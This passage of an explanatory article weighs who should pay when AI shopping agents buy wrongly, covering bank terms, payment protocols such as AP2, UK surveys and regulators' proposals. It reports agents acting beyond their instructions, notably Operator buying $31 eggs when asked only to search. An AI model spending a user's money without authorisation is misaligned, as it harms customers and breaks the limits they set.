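Several large US banks have tried to use their contracts to make customers bear the loss. TechRadar reports that in November Citibank followed JPMorgan and Bank of America in telling customers that they are responsible for what third-party agents do in their accounts, even if somebody hacks the agent. Citizens and PNC made similar changes.

When an agent simply makes a mistake, these terms mostly repeat what US law already provides. They are more doubtful when a criminal has taken over the agent, because customers can't waive their federal rights over unauthorised electronic transfers, and a customer who let an agent pay her gas bill did not obviously authorise a thief's payments. UK banks would also find it hard to impose such terms, because they generally can't contract out of the refund rules for consumers.

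### A dozen eggs for $31

There are few well-documented cases of an agent spending money wrongly. According to TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts*, banks have found agents doing more in customers' accounts than the customers asked for, but the reports don't establish any financial losses.

In the clearest example, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler tested OpenAI's Operator in February 2025 by asking it to find cheap eggs for delivery. It bought a dozen through his Instacart account for $31.43, including delivery and other charges, although he hadn't told it to buy anything. OpenAI acknowledged that Operator should have asked for confirmation first. This was an early version, so the episode is weak evidence of how often current agents make this mistake.

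Fowler had asked for a search, so he could argue more strongly than the jacket buyer that he never authorised a purchase. But he had let the agent use an account with a saved card, and neither the shop nor the bank could tell from the order that he only wanted a price. In the UK, the 14-day right to return goods wouldn't have covered the eggs either.

### What the payment schemes record

Several new schemes are designed to give the shop and the bank this missing information. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025, records the customer's instructions in *mandates*, digital documents that she signs with a cryptographic key so that later changes can be detected.

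If she is present for the purchase, she signs the final basket, which lists the exact items and price. If the agent will buy later, she signs an *intent mandate* in advance, with conditions such as a price limit and an expiry time. In the original version she could also name approved shops or require refundable items, which would help with the hotel room. A separate record shows the bank that an agent was involved and whether the customer was present.

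Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay, both announced in April 2025, give the agent a token to use instead of the card number. The customer can limit how the agent uses the token. According to Mondaq, Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to register, verify the customer's instructions, enforce her limits and keep records of each transaction.

A customer can withdraw permission by having the token cancelled, and she keeps her ordinary card. As with a broker's faulty agent, this is safer than telling the agent to stop. Other companies may already hold a signed AP2 mandate, so a short expiry time is useful. Mills found that withdrawal works differently on each platform. A careful customer would cancel the token first, then disconnect the agent, then check with shops for open orders. Withdrawing permission doesn't recover money the agent has already spent.

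A signed instruction is good evidence of what the customer agreed to, but it doesn't return any money. If she signed an intent mandate for a women's jacket under £200, it helps her show that the agent was wrong to buy a child's coat or spend £450. If she glanced at the final basket and signed for the child's coat, her signature helps the shop and the bank. Neither mandate shows whether she understood what she signed.

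AP2 leaves refunds to the rules of whichever payment method the agent used. With Visa or Mastercard, those are the ordinary chargeback rules, which are little help with the coat. American Express went further in April 2026, launching what The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* calls the first scheme-level protection for agents' purchases. As of November, American Express was the only credit card provider that protected customers against incorrect AI purchases, according to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*.

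### What UK customers say they would accept

For the Mills review, Yonder Consulting ran an online survey in April 2026 of 5,026 UK adults with bank or savings accounts. Fewer people were willing to use AI that acted more independently: 36% would use AI that assists them, 30% AI that acts with their permission, and 20% AI that acts on its own within goals they had set. The survey asked about imagined products, so the answers may not predict what people will do.

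Of those surveyed, 67% worried about a lack of protection if something goes wrong, and 68% worried about misuse of their data. When asked what would make them more willing to use AI, people most often chose clear protections (32%). Yet only 40% knew that they have no formal route to redress if they act on financial advice from a general-purpose AI service. Some people may therefore delegate more to AI than they would if they knew who would bear the loss.

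Other surveys suggest that customers are most cautious about letting AI make the purchase. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) cites one in which 66% of respondents trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order. In another survey, 60% said they would stop using a shopping agent after a single mistake.

### Proposals without a rule yet

Mills recommends that the FCA consider leading work on a framework for agents in finance. The framework would set minimum conditions for a customer's instructions, including their scope, limits and withdrawal, and link each agent to an identifiable person or firm. The UK has no register of companies that operate agents, so a bank can't easily tell a genuine agent from an impostor.

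He prefers to build these standards into Open Finance, a UK plan for customers to share their financial data securely between firms. That would cover savings, loans and insurance as well as payments. But he admits Open Finance may develop more slowly than AI agents.

In July the UK government asked whether its rules on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments need to change for AI agents, but it did not propose an answer (*Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation*, 2026). In its AI plan, published the same day, the Treasury promised a "trust framework" covering legal liability and the identity of agents, according to GoCardless. Legal 500 reports that the FCA said in October it would work with industry and AI labs on agents' identity, authority and accountability, and would extend its incident reporting to significant AI failures and near-misses.

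In November, the FCA then published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which asks firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an AI agent and what liabilities they would take on (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*). Firms should also work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and how to help the customer if something goes wrong. These are sensible questions, but a customer can't use them to claim back a £450 loss.

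Competition regulators have started with the terms on which companies offer AI agents. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority said in November that Meta had changed its consumer terms for Muse after discussions with the regulator, according to Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026).

### Who should pay?

The best argument for leaving the loss with the customer is that she chose the agent, wrote the instruction and decided how much it could spend. If other people had to pay, she would have less reason to set a low limit. But she can't inspect or correct the software, and a customer who wrote "size 12, under £200" was not careless. A £450 mistake also hurts her much more than it would a bank.

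Requiring the bank to refund the customer would be simplest for her. She already knows how to contact the bank, and it can spread the cost over many customers. Freshfields raises the even split of UK fraud refunds as a model, which would also divide the cost between two banks.

Banks would struggle to fund refunds for agents' mistakes because they earn very little from each purchase. On a £100 consumer credit card payment in the UK, the bank's share of the shop's fee is generally capped at 30p. If one agent purchase in 200 were wrong and couldn't be returned, refunds would cost the bank an average of 50p per purchase. The bank would probably block agents or ask the customer to confirm every payment. Mills expects regulated firms to require such confirmation if they can't tell who would be liable, which would remove much of the reason for having an agent.

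The shop is the last to see the order before the sale, and it can often take the goods back and resell them. Pinsent Masons expects that rules may require retailers to check an agent's authority before they complete a sale. Such a check could have stopped the £450 purchase, but not the £180 one, because many people want a child's coat. Small shops might also struggle to check dozens of kinds of agent.

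Some retailers refuse agents. Centrum.cz's *Když AI nakoupí špatně, kdo vrátí peníze?* reports that Amazon blocked Muse's shopping assistant, partly because, Amazon said, the agent didn't identify itself well enough. The article also describes a joint paper in which six banks, including NatWest and Bank of America, say they want agents' purchases to be recognisable and the customer's consent to be traceable afterwards, which would make it easier to decide who was at fault.

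The case for making the agent's provider bear the loss is strongest when the customer's instruction was clear. The provider can correct the software for every customer at once, and has more reason to do so if it pays for the mistakes. But it isn't always obvious who the provider is. One company may build the model, another the shopping app and a third the tool that reads prices. UK Finance (2025) warns that liability is hard to assign along such a chain, and that one agent's flaw can spread errors to others. The provider might also be abroad or have no money, and a customer who runs free software on her own computer may have no provider to claim from.

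Who should pay depends on the mistake. It would be reasonable to make the bank pay if it ignored a limit it had agreed to enforce, and to make the shop pay if it received a signed £200 limit and charged £450. If neither the bank nor the shop could see the limit, or if the agent bought a child's coat despite a clear instruction, the agent's provider should pay whatever the customer can't recover by returning the item.

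A customer shouldn't have to investigate which company failed before getting her money back. For payments above a recorded limit, the bank could refund her first and then claim from the shop or the agent's provider. This rule would need a way to make foreign providers pay, perhaps by requiring a deposit or insurance before their agents can use a card network.

A customer would still bear some losses. If she asks her agent for "something nice for my sister, up to £200" and her sister hates the £180 vase it buys, the agent has done what she asked. She can return the vase if the shop allows it, but nobody owes her compensation for the agent's choice.
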